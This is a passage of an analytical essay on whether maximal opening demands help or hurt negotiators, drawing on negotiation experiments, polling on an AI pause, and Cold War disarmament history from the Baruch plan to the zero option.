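Almost all this evidence comes from artificial settings. Of the 374 results, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 came from people who would deal with each other only once. *Winning a battle but losing the war* raises the possibility that an extreme first offer hurts the proposer in later dealings. That matters more for governments, since a buyer who dislikes one seller can find another, but Washington and Moscow could negotiate their missile limits only with each other. Unlike a buyer and seller, the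 parties to a missile treaty also have to monitor each other for years afterwards, and a side angered during the negotiations may be less willing to let inspectors in.

### Asking for less after a refusal

A campaigner who would settle for mandatory testing might first ask for a full halt, hoping that the refusal will make testing easier to get. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, tested it on 72 students at Arizona State University. They asked students to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Before making that request, they asked some of the students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. Students who had refused this larger request agreed to the zoo trip much more often than students who heard only about the zoo.

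Cialdini and colleagues explained the result by reciprocity, arguing that the student feels obliged to make a concession because the requester seems to have made one. In SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, Oliver Genschow describes how he and his colleagues repeated the experiment 45 years later with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. They found almost the same pattern, and further analysis supported the reciprocity explanation.

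The technique seems better at getting people to agree than at getting them to act. According to Medical Xpress (2012), Feeley and colleagues found that it wins verbal agreement but is far less successful at getting people to hand over money. Similarly, a government might sign a smaller agreement because its rival has reduced its demands, then fail to ratify it or quietly neglect its terms. A state that limits its weapons also risks being cheated, unlike a student who agrees to visit the zoo, and feeling obliged to return a concession won't reassure its defence ministry that the rival will comply.

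If the technique works because of reciprocity, the concession also has to look real. Legislators who learn from a campaign's strategy paper that the campaign always planned to settle for testing have little reason to feel they owe it anything.

### An extreme group beside a moderate one

Often one group makes the extreme demand and another asks for less, as in the claim that Extinction Rebellion's 2025 target helped make 2050 acceptable. Neither group has made a concession, so reciprocity can't explain the result. Sociologists call the extreme group a radical flank. In theory, it makes the moderates look more reasonable, but it may also damage the whole movement's reputation.

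In 2022, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran experiments on the animal rights and climate movements. They found that a group using radical tactics raised support for a moderate group in the same movement, because people identified more with the moderates. They also varied how radical the group's agenda was, and found that the tactics produced the effect rather than the agenda. The experiments therefore give little support to the argument that maximal demands help moderates in the same way, since a group can make a radical demand by conventional means, as MIRI does, for example.

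Two experiments in *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, also focused on tactics. Participants read a fake newspaper article about a protest that was either entirely peaceful or had a radical flank. In one experiment, 485 people read about a British university that was cutting back its sustainable catering, and the radical flank raised support for the moderate protesters. In the other, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking in the United States, and the radical flank lowered support for the radicals. People in the American experiment who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

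Feinberg and Willer also worked with Chloe Kovacheff on six experiments, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 result. A radical group can lose sympathy for itself while making a moderate group more attractive, which helps the moderates as long as the public can tell the two groups apart. Telling them apart may be hard in the AI debate, since people use "pause" for several different demands.

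### When an adversary makes the proposal

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses it as a barrier to settling disputes. In the best-known experiment, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. They described the same plan to everyone but varied who they said had proposed it.

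| Named author of the plan | Share who thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Attributing the plan to Reagan instead of the analysts raised the figure by 10 points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered it by 36. The reaction to Gorbachev's name could be reasonable, since a pedestrian who can't judge missile numbers might take his support as a sign that the plan suited the Soviet Union. But it would be a mistake to assume that anything good for the Soviet Union must be bad for the United States, because a treaty can make both safer. The experiment can't distinguish a sensible inference from simple dislike, since Gorbachev's name could prompt either.

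In an actual conflict, people may think less of even their own government's plan. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews liked a peace plan written by Israel less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. Hawkish Jews also distrusted a dovish government of their own country. Like Arabs, they thought a proposal credited to it was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but dovish Jews did not.

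In a third study, Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who proposed them. If they do, distrust should hurt vague demands most, because a suspicious reader can interpret "strong public buy-in" in more ways than a limit of 340 missiles. Exact terms and an inspection plan might reduce this effect, though these studies didn't test that.

Making an offer can also reduce its appeal. In research at Stanford during apartheid, students rated plans for the university to sell its South African assets more highly while the plans were hypothetical than after the university had announced what it would do. A government that loses interest in a concession once its rival offers it may be reacting the same way, so its loss of interest is weaker evidence that it never wanted a deal.

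The rival's reply can change how people at home see the original offer. In another experiment, Israeli Jews judged an Israeli concession differently depending on whether a news report said the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. A proposer trying to predict how much a refusal would help them at home has to account for this effect.

These experiments tested pedestrians and survey respondents, and the officials who negotiate treaties may react differently. Officials know more about the terms, so they should rely less on who proposed them, but they have also spent their careers studying the adversary's deceptions, which may make them more suspicious. A neutral sponsor may help in either case. In an earlier Israeli experiment, people judged a compromise more favourably when it was presented in the news as an American appeal than as a Palestinian one.

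### Leaders who back down

Audience costs, the punishment that voters inflict on a leader who backs down, are hard to find in the historical record because leaders who fear them should avoid empty threats, so voters may seldom get the chance to impose them. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by putting experiments inside opinion surveys, and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions.

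Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval she loses by going to war. If backing down would lose her 10 points and fighting would lose her 20, she has a strong reason to back down, and her rival can work this out. They ran two large survey experiments with representative samples and measured approval of the president after every possible outcome, including war.

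Voters may also dislike the threat itself, in which case a president can lose support among doves as soon as she threatens force and among hawks when she fails to use it. The political damage from backing down then depends on whose votes she needs. Bearce and Cook (2015) described the experimental results on audience costs as somewhat mixed. Critics who studied historical crises also argued that authoritarian governments don't interpret democratic threats as the theory assumes. If they are right, a president's public promise may limit her choices without convincing the government she is threatening.

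### Public support for an AI pause

According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), about 60% of respondents in 2023 supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. If the two samples are comparable, some people supported the pause without being very worried about extinction. These figures are weak evidence of support for a treaty, because poll respondents can support a pause without considering what happens if a rival keeps training.

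More detailed surveys can also leave this out. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a 2025 paper on public attitudes to AI, measured support for bans by averaging respondents' ratings, from 1 to 7, of three statements. These supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train such systems, and a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs. Because the last two bans are global, respondents rating them don't have to consider a country that refuses to join. Someone who would oppose an American ban without China could still give the data centre statement a 7.

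An experiment could test this directly by randomly giving each person one of four versions of a treaty. China would either join or stay out, and inspectors would either be able to count the chips in data centres or have no way to check. If people care about China cheating, inspection should raise support more when China joins, because otherwise there is no Chinese promise to check. The researchers could also name either Washington or Beijing as the treaty's author, to see whether Americans rate an AI proposal lower when it comes from China, as they did a missile proposal when it came from Gorbachev.

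## Disarmament plans of the early Cold War, 1946 to 1962

Between 1946 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed more than once to abolish their most powerful weapons, but neither gave up a single bomb by agreement. Each accused the other of making offers it hoped would be refused. Some of the private records are now open, so researchers can compare what the two governments said at the United Nations with what their leaders said in private.

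### The American plan of June 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on international control of atomic energy, and David Lilienthal chaired its board of consultants. They recommended an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry. The consultants saw their work as "a place to begin" and not a final plan, according to the foreword to the State Department's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) treats Acheson's effort as a sincere attempt to prevent an arms race.

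President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, and Baruch made it stricter. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, proposed an authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that might threaten world security and would license and inspect the rest. One of its first jobs would be to survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium.

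International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, an inspector who found one in national hands would have found a violation, without having to work out whether the operator was diverting material to make bombs, as he would if governments could run their own reactors.

Baruch also wanted punishment to be certain. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic agreement, because there would be little time to act. A government that seized one of the authority's plants on its own soil might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Atomic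 Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that their report had deliberately avoided both enforcement and the veto.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place. Baruch also made this promise subject to American constitutional processes, which gave Congress a say.

### The Soviet reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required governments to destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect. Gromyko explained that other measures might follow, including a system of control and decisions about sanctions (quoted in Pilat 1988, *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*).

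| Question | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants? | An international authority | National governments |
| What happens first? | The authority sets up controls | Governments destroy their bombs |
| Who checks? | The authority's managers and inspectors | Nobody, until a later agreement |
| Can a great power veto its own punishment? | No | Yes |

Washington could not accept Gromyko's order of events because it would have had to destroy the only atomic bombs in the world with no assurance that Moscow wasn't secretly building some. Moscow objected to foreign ownership and to losing the veto. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to stop its own bomb research and open its uranium mines to foreigners while the Americans still had their weapons. Nogee (1960) points out in *The diplomacy of disarmament* that if the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would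 still have known how to make a bomb, and judges that the plan would have served American interests well.

Each side would therefore have gained if the other had accepted its plan. A proposer that puts the rival's concessions first reduces its own loss, L, if the rival cheats. With B = 10 and S = 2, cutting L from 20 to 2 lowers the acceptance threshold from 0.73 to 0.33, so the proposer can welcome acceptance even from a rival it thinks will probably cheat. Inspection also lowers L, but can do so for both sides. Putting the rival's concessions first shifts the risk to the rival, which gives it a good reason to refuse.

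Soviet officials also doubted that any controller could be neutral. Nogee quotes the newspaper Pravda, which argued that nobody could find "independent people" to run the agency, and the diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky, who asked why its staff might not act in bad faith as governments might. Most countries on a control board would have been non-communist, and Moscow expected them to vote together.

In the summer of 1946, Gromyko told a closed committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to a press report headed *Atomic Energy*. He was right about the guarantee, but Baruch had asked for inspection as a way to catch violators early. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reports Gromyko's complaint that no country had the right to insist that others "accept our plan" or have no convention. He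 also remarked that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control.

On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their nuclear weapons programs.

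### The joker

Nogee, a political scientist, concluded from fourteen years of such exchanges that every plan from either side contained proposals with wide popular appeal and at least one of what he called a "joker", a clause the other side could not possibly accept. The proposer could then tell the world that its rival opposed disarmament. Nogee and John Spanier later wrote *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship* (1962).

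The argument over troop numbers gives the theory its best support, because in that case each side did move towards the other:

- In 1952 the Western powers proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men for the American, Soviet and Chinese forces. Moscow wanted every major power to cut its troops by a third, which would have kept its own larger army larger.
- On 10 May 1955 Moscow accepted almost exactly the Western figures, on condition that states close their bases on foreign territory. In practice this meant breaking up NATO.
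- In 1956 the Americans rejected the figures they had once proposed and asked for 2.5 million. Harold Stassen, their negotiator, said that Moscow had taken the old numbers without the conditions that went with them.
- Moscow came up to 2.5 million later that year, but only as part of an unconditional ban on using nuclear weapons, with no mention of controls. In April 1957 it made a further concession and added a second round of cuts to 1.5 million.
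- That summer Washington offered further cuts of its own if the two sides made progress on their political disputes. Moscow refused, and the talks on manpower stopped.

Nogee argues that the two governments could move closer on numbers because each introduced a new joker whenever it discarded an old one. Both sides' conduct fits this account. The American retreat of 1956 counts especially against the view that only Moscow did this, although Nogee found the pattern clearer in Soviet proposals.

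A weakness of the theory is that any clause the rival rejects can look like a joker afterwards. Moscow had real military reasons for wanting American troops out of Europe, and Washington had real reasons for keeping them there. Nogee thought some jokers might have been bargaining points or the remains of quarrels inside a government, and he rejected the idea that the leaders were simply playing a cynical game with public opinion. An unacceptable clause can also become acceptable later, as happened with the American missile proposal of 1981.

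A clause looks more like a joker than a sincere condition if the plan would have worked without it, or if the proposer never offered to drop it. Baruch's veto clause looks like a joker on both counts. Nogee argues that the plan didn't need it, because if Moscow had broken the agreement, the Western powers could have acted under the Charter's right of self-defence, losing only the moral support of a Security Council resolution. The Americans also never offered to drop the clause. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Baruch's drafting ensured a Soviet refusal, but neither country was ready for such an agreement anyway.

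### What the leaders said in private

The American records suggest indecision more than a plot to get the plan refused. In one discussion recorded in the State Department's atomic energy files, Admiral Turner worried that the public thought the United States had agreed to destroy its bombs once the authority was working. He wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff to give a final opinion before anyone made a definite commitment. Baruch's colleague John Hancock admitted that their thinking had not "completely jelled" on whether there should be any atomic bombs anywhere in the world. A world with none seemed simpler, but it left open how anyone would deal with a violator. People who wanted only a refusal had little need to work on that problem. But the discussion also shows how unprepared the Americans were for the plan to be accepted, and Nogee doubted that Congress would have gone along if it had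 been.

The Soviet records suggest more clearly that the position was meant for an audience. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for not covering the subject, and suggested adding special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin approved two days later.

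This offer is weak evidence of sincerity, because the inspectors would have answered to a council in which Stalin held a veto. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had also started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

If Gromyko was right, Baruch's veto clause gave Stalin a convenient reason to refuse but didn't cause the failure, and a softer American plan would probably have failed too. Yet neither side seems to have been merely bluffing. Pilat calls the Soviet replies to American plans "unverifiable by design", but he also concedes that Moscow may have meant its 1950s proposals seriously, because American acceptance would have given it one-sided advantages. The same reasoning fits both plans of 1946, since each government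 would have welcomed an acceptance it had little reason to expect.

### Khrushchev's offer to abolish all armies

By Nogee's account, there were no serious disarmament negotiations from mid-1948 until the spring of 1954. When talks resumed, abolition had become much harder to verify. In 1946 an authority could have tracked nearly all of the world's uranium from the mine on. By the mid-1950s both countries had large stocks, and no inspector could be sure of finding material that a government had made years earlier and hidden. The Soviet government acknowledged this problem in its May 1955 plan.

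On 18 September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the UN General Assembly that all states should disarm completely within four years. He wanted to abolish armies, navies, air forces, nuclear weapons, war ministries and even military schools. Diplomats called this general and complete disarmament. In the first stage, according to a United Nations record of the debate, the Soviet Union, the United States and China would each reduce their forces to 1.7 million men, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. In the second stage, states would disband their remaining forces and close their foreign bases, and in the third they would destroy their nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had wanted nuclear weapons destroyed first in 1946, when it had none, but now that it had its own it left them until last.

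Khrushchev called for an international control body but said strict control would follow a disarmament agreement. His government warned the West against "inflated control requirements". He also offered a smaller plan in case the West rejected the large one. Its five points included a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe, a non-aggression pact and the withdrawal of all foreign troops from Europe, the condition the West had been refusing since 1955.

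The Western governments had no agreed answer. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, had presented his own three-stage plan for comprehensive disarmament the day before, with inspection against surprise attack in its second stage, but Khrushchev's speech got most of the publicity. Jules Moch of France urged governments to deal first with missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons, before these too became impossible to control. Eisenhower had ordered a review of American policy. He wrote that November that even the best agreement would carry some risk of evasion, which governments had to weigh against the enormous risks of an unrestrained arms race.

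In February 1960 Moscow hosted a public meeting on disarmament, where the novelist Ilya Ehrenburg was among the speakers. A state publisher issued the speeches in English as *Disarmament Conference of the Soviet Public* (1960). A committee of five Western and five communist countries began work in March. In June the Soviet side moved the abolition of all carriers of nuclear weapons into the first stage of its plan, which was close to Moch's idea. This may have been a concession, or an attempt to divide France from the United States. The downing of an American spy plane had already wrecked a summit in Paris, and the communist delegations walked out of the committee before the end of June.

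In a secret memorandum to the Soviet leadership dated 8 December, *Khrushchev Memorandum to CC CPSU Presidium*, Khrushchev (1959) wrote that his disarmament proposal had been so well received that even opponents of disarmament could not reject it openly. He expected them to delay, and feared that his initiative would lose its force in the "labyrinths of the Committee". To keep the advantage, he proposed cutting the Soviet armed forces by a million or a million and a half men, whatever other countries did. He wrote that some honest people suspected the disarmament plan was a tactical move, and that a real cut would answer their doubts.

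This looks like a costly signal. The CC CPSU Presidium's *About Further Steps in the Struggle for Reduction of International Tension* (1959) records the leadership's approval six days later, and in January 1960 Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million troops. But the memorandum shows that he didn't consider it much of a sacrifice. He thought that rockets had made a huge army pointless and that the money would do more good in the economy. He also thought that if the West kept its large armies, they would drain Western budgets and help the Soviet side. A leader with no interest in a treaty could have made the same cut for the same reasons. State Department records show that when Moscow announced an earlier cut of 300,000 troops in January 1958, the American ambassador took it as a further sign that Moscow didn't expect serious disarmament talks soon.

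Three months after proposing to abolish every army on earth, Khrushchev also told his colleagues that "we cannot be left without an army and we do not want to be". He was discussing what to do without a treaty, so the remark doesn't prove that he would have broken one. But the memorandum covers prestige at length and doesn't address what the Soviet Union should do if the West accepted his plan.

None of this means Khrushchev was feigning his concern about nuclear war. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* contrasts him with Lenin and Stalin, who used disarmament mainly as propaganda, and says his government believed it had to avoid nuclear war under any circumstances. He seems to have wanted lower tension, a cheaper army and a propaganda victory, and offering total disarmament could help him achieve all three even if the West refused. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he suspended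 the troop cuts.

### The McCloy-Zorin principles

That same summer, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, tried to agree on what a disarmament treaty should contain. They published a joint statement of principles on 20 September 1961, three weeks after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests. The two governments accepted the goal of general and complete disarmament, under which states would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and for a UN peace force. Disarmament would proceed in stages, each with a time limit and none giving either side a military advantage. An international organisation would verify every step. Its inspectors would have access without veto to all places as necessary for verification, so Moscow had in principle given up the veto over inspectors that it had defended since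 1946.

The principles left out a sentence McCloy had wanted, which called for inspectors to confirm that the forces each side kept did not exceed the agreed levels. Zorin would let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons but not count the ones that remained, because he regarded counting them as espionage. The two men exchanged letters on the disagreement the day they published the principles.

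Suppose two countries agree to cut their missiles from 1,000 to 700, but one actually has 1,200. Inspectors can verify that it destroys 300, but it will still have 900. To discover this, they would have to search the whole country for missiles, which could also expose it to attack. Moscow had another reason to fear a count, because it would have confirmed Soviet weakness. Khrushchev had boasted of rockets that could "virtually shatter the world", but by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

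In April 1962 the United States proposed inspections that would expose less of each country at once. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the weapons in each, and the other side would choose which zones to search. More zones would open as disarmament went on. A state that hid missiles in one of ten zones would have a 30% chance of being caught by the time three zones, chosen at random, had been searched. The Soviet Union did not accept this either, whether because it meant to cheat or because it wanted to hide its weakness.

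### The turn to smaller agreements

It is hard to say how much of the deadlock the maximal plans caused. Nogee blamed the Cold War itself, arguing that governments that fear each other will not give up weapons, however modest the proposal. But the plans made it easy for each side to avoid smaller steps by tying them to larger ones. In June 1957 Moscow agreed to international control posts on its territory to supervise a nuclear test ban. Washington accepted the idea in principle, then demanded that the ban come with a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons. Nogee called this demand the American "joker", meaning a condition the other side could not accept.

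Some officials wanted to separate small steps from large ones. Stassen, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, told Zorin in 1957 that the Americans had authority to seek a partial, safeguarded first step. The test ban talks became much more practical when Washington dropped its extra condition in 1958 and early 1959. Experts from both blocs agreed that about 180 control posts around the world could detect most explosions. They made an exception for small underground tests, which look much like earthquakes on a seismograph and might require a site visit. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts this moratorium as a partial success that later failed.

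Scholars were also moving toward limiting weapons without waiting for their abolition. *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American academic journal *Daedalus*, gathered papers on this approach. In its foreword Jerome Wiesner, a presidential science adviser, complained that people had put little intellectual effort into the subject. He urged governments to try out the results of careful studies without "insisting on a blueprint to completion".

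By early 1963 the dispute over a complete test ban had narrowed to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union would accept two or three, the United States wanted at least seven, and they never agreed on a number. Instead, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments without sending inspectors into the other country. The treaty did not ban underground tests.

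The treaty's critics thought it avoided the real problem. A later essay in The New York Review of Books presented it as the outstanding example of how disarmament talks were a "theater of delusion". Both countries kept testing underground, and Pilat describes the agreements of the 1960s as peripheral to the strategic rivalry. Still, the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had done much to turn world opinion against the tests.

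The McCloy-Zorin principles had allowed for such agreements by stating that the search for a total programme should not delay earlier measures. General and complete disarmament remained the official goal, and the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised to negotiate towards it. In 1977 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told the General Assembly that physical disarmament had not even started.

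## The zero option: a demand expected to fail that became a treaty

In October 1977, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt gave a speech in London about the nuclear balance in Europe. The Soviet Union had begun deploying a new missile, the SS-20, which carried several warheads and could hit any Western European capital. Schmidt argued that the superpowers' talks on long-range weapons had made the American promise to defend Europe less credible, and he wanted NATO to respond.

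In December 1979 NATO decided that the United States would start stationing 572 missiles in Western Europe by the end of 1983 and meanwhile try to persuade Moscow to reduce its own. Some were Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could reach Soviet targets very quickly, and the rest were slower cruise missiles. Years of mass protest followed. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, the British foreign secretary Lord Carrington warned the new Reagan administration that the deployment could "become unstuck" in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands unless the promised talks went ahead.

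On 18 November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20 missiles and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. This became known as the zero option. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* points out that Moscow would have had to remove 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy American missiles that did not yet exist.

### What American officials expected

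On 13 October 1981 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told the National Security Council that the Soviets would "certainly reject" the offer. He added that whichever answer they gave, the Americans would be "shown as the White Hats". Both remarks appear in *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter from a biography of Paul Nitze, who became the chief American negotiator.

Four weeks later the head of the CIA's arms control staff described the thinking more bluntly in *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981). He wrote that officials generally agreed that no conceivable agreement was both negotiable with Moscow and in the American interest, although the paper for the meeting omitted this. Political aims therefore came first: keeping allied governments behind the deployment and convincing the European and American publics that Soviet stubbornness was preventing an agreement.

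Officials seldom record the strategic purpose of a demand so openly. The same CIA official expected and valued a Soviet refusal, but he also wanted to make sure that acceptance would do no harm. He recommended a "credible" version of the zero option, which the allies would strongly support and which would leave the United States militarily better off if the Soviets agreed to it. Weinberger's department wanted to include a shorter-range missile, the SS-12/22, but the official objected that neither allies nor critics would take such an offer seriously.

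Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, was the zero option's chief advocate, and according to Time, Weinberger followed his lead. Accounts of Perle's reasoning conflict. According to a Los Angeles Times column of June 1986, *Arms Control—the Art of the Impossible*, he expected that a Soviet refusal would oblige the allies to take the American missiles. But the CIA memorandum reports that Perle thought the allies would never accept them in the end, and that he saw little military sense in the plan. If so, he was offering to give up missiles he expected never to reach Europe, and Soviet acceptance would have favoured the United States. According to an article on History News Network, Perle later recalled that Weinberger had at first been "afraid that the Soviets would accept it".

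Secretary of State Alexander Haig disliked the proposal because he too thought Moscow would refuse it. He called it "not negotiable" and warned that people would suspect the administration of a "frivolous propaganda exercise", or of using the talks as cover for building more weapons. His department and the arms control agency wanted to name zero as the preferred outcome and tell Moscow from the start that equal ceilings above zero were also possible.

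Nitze doubted that the talks would end at zero, but he thought zero was a good opening position. On the day of Reagan's speech he had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who said he could not believe the president was serious. Nitze answered that he could not believe the latest Soviet proposals were serious either. He also said he hoped for an agreement by February.

Reagan seems to have wanted what he asked for. In January 1982 he wrote in his diary that even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many, and that if anyone walked away from the talks it would have to be the Soviets. According to minutes quoted by War on the Rocks, he told advisers in December 1984 that his goal was "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". He also had a Western European audience in mind, and Wittner quotes him as saying that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics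 in Western Europe".

Officials later disagreed about whether the administration had designed the offer to fail. Thomas Graham, a lawyer at the arms control agency, claimed that its purpose was to ensure that the talks failed and the deployment went ahead. Others denied this. The records from 1981 show that most officials expected a refusal, which is not the same as hoping for one, and Reagan, Weinberger and Nitze probably did not all hope for the same outcome.

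The offer was popular with allied governments. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told Parliament on 3 December that she warmly welcomed it (Hansard, 1981). Six days later Weinberger noted after a meeting that she was "absolutely delighted" with it, according to a catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* archive.

### The walk in the woods

Moscow replied with a demand just as hard to accept. Each side would keep no more than 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, and British and French weapons would count towards the American total. The plan would have kept all the new American missiles out of Europe.

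Nitze decided to look for a compromise himself. On 17 July 1982 he went for a walk outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and showed him four papers. One set out what each government would never agree to, starting with the assumption that Moscow would not accept the zero option. Another listed fifteen elements of a possible deal, under which the Soviet Union would sharply reduce its SS-20s and NATO would deploy a limited number of cruise missiles and no Pershing IIs.

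Nobody in Washington had approved the papers. A National Security Council official complained that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation" and might have undercut the zero option by showing that the Americans would settle for something else. Reagan rejected the terms in *Private INF Exchange*, a secret White House directive of 15 September 1982. He would not give up the fast Pershing II while the Soviets kept their fast SS-20s, and he added that zero was the best way to ensure effective verification. The directive left the private channel open, but Moscow would have to propose an alternative if it still opposed zero. Nitze's superiors were annoyed, and an essay in The New York Review of Books mentions displeasure in Moscow as well.

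Washington expected the Soviets to use the same tactics. In November 1982 William Casey, the CIA director, warned Reagan that Moscow might soon make an "unacceptable but publicly appealing offer" and blame American inflexibility when the talks failed. Casey passed on Nitze's guess that the offer would be 200 missiles on each side, counting British and French ones. This would have contained a joker of the kind Nogee found in the 1950s, because Moscow had about 200 SS-20s in the European part of the country and could scrap its obsolete missiles while keeping every modern one.

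In March 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that Nitze should offer an interim reduction "while still claiming zero is our ultimate goal". Two weeks later Reagan proposed that both sides reduce to an equal number of warheads worldwide. This was a real retreat from the all-or-nothing demand, but the deployment date was close and the talks produced no agreement. The West German parliament approved the Pershing IIs on 22 November, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day. The zero option had already succeeded by the aims in the CIA memorandum, since the missiles were going into Europe with allied consent and Moscow had left the talks.

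### The verdict of June 1986

In early 1985, an essay in The New York Review of Books called the zero option "late and unlamented" and said that almost everyone outside the administration had seen it only as a sign that the Americans weren't negotiating seriously.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in January 1986 he published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages by the end of the century. It looked like another proposal expected to fail, and in part it was. According to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrey Grachev, cited by the National Security Archive, its drafters thought of it much as the Americans had thought of the zero option. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London commented that if Reagan and Gorbachev both knew abolition was unachievable, they deserved criticism for "peddling humbug to a gullible and hopeful public".

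The Los Angeles Times column quoted this remark in June and accused both powers of making "impossible proposals" so that nothing would happen and the other side would get the blame. It called the zero option a classic case and mocked Gorbachev's latest offer, under which NATO and the Warsaw Pact would each cut their troops in Europe by 100,000 to 150,000. Eighteen months later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty based on the zero option, and a year after that Gorbachev told the United Nations he would make major troop cuts.

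The columnist may have been right about Perle's motives but was wrong to infer the proposal's prospects from them. Perle's opinion of arms control had no bearing on what a later Soviet leader would find worth accepting.

A naval officer gave a more careful account the same month in *Nuclear Arms Control* (Davis, 1986), a paper for a State Department seminar. Davis described the talks as "theater", arguing that Western voters wanted agreements but expected the Soviets to cheat. Endless talks let voters believe their governments were trying, and spared everyone from deciding whether to trust Moscow. But Davis also noted that nobody in the West knew what the Soviet leadership would accept, and that a breakthrough might come if either side made an attractive offer.

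### Moscow accepts

At their summit in Iceland in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads on missiles of this class, with none in Europe. But Gorbachev had made this agreement conditional on a larger package that included limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against ballistic missiles. Reagan refused those limits, so the missile agreement failed too.

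The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes records showing that on 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser, urged Gorbachev to untie the package. His reasons were mainly political. He argued that Reagan was weak after the Iran-Contra scandal and that only a major Soviet initiative would get his administration to negotiate before its term ended. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and Yakovlev thought a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. The Soviet move, too, was therefore partly aimed at Western European opinion. The Politburo agreed to it the following day.

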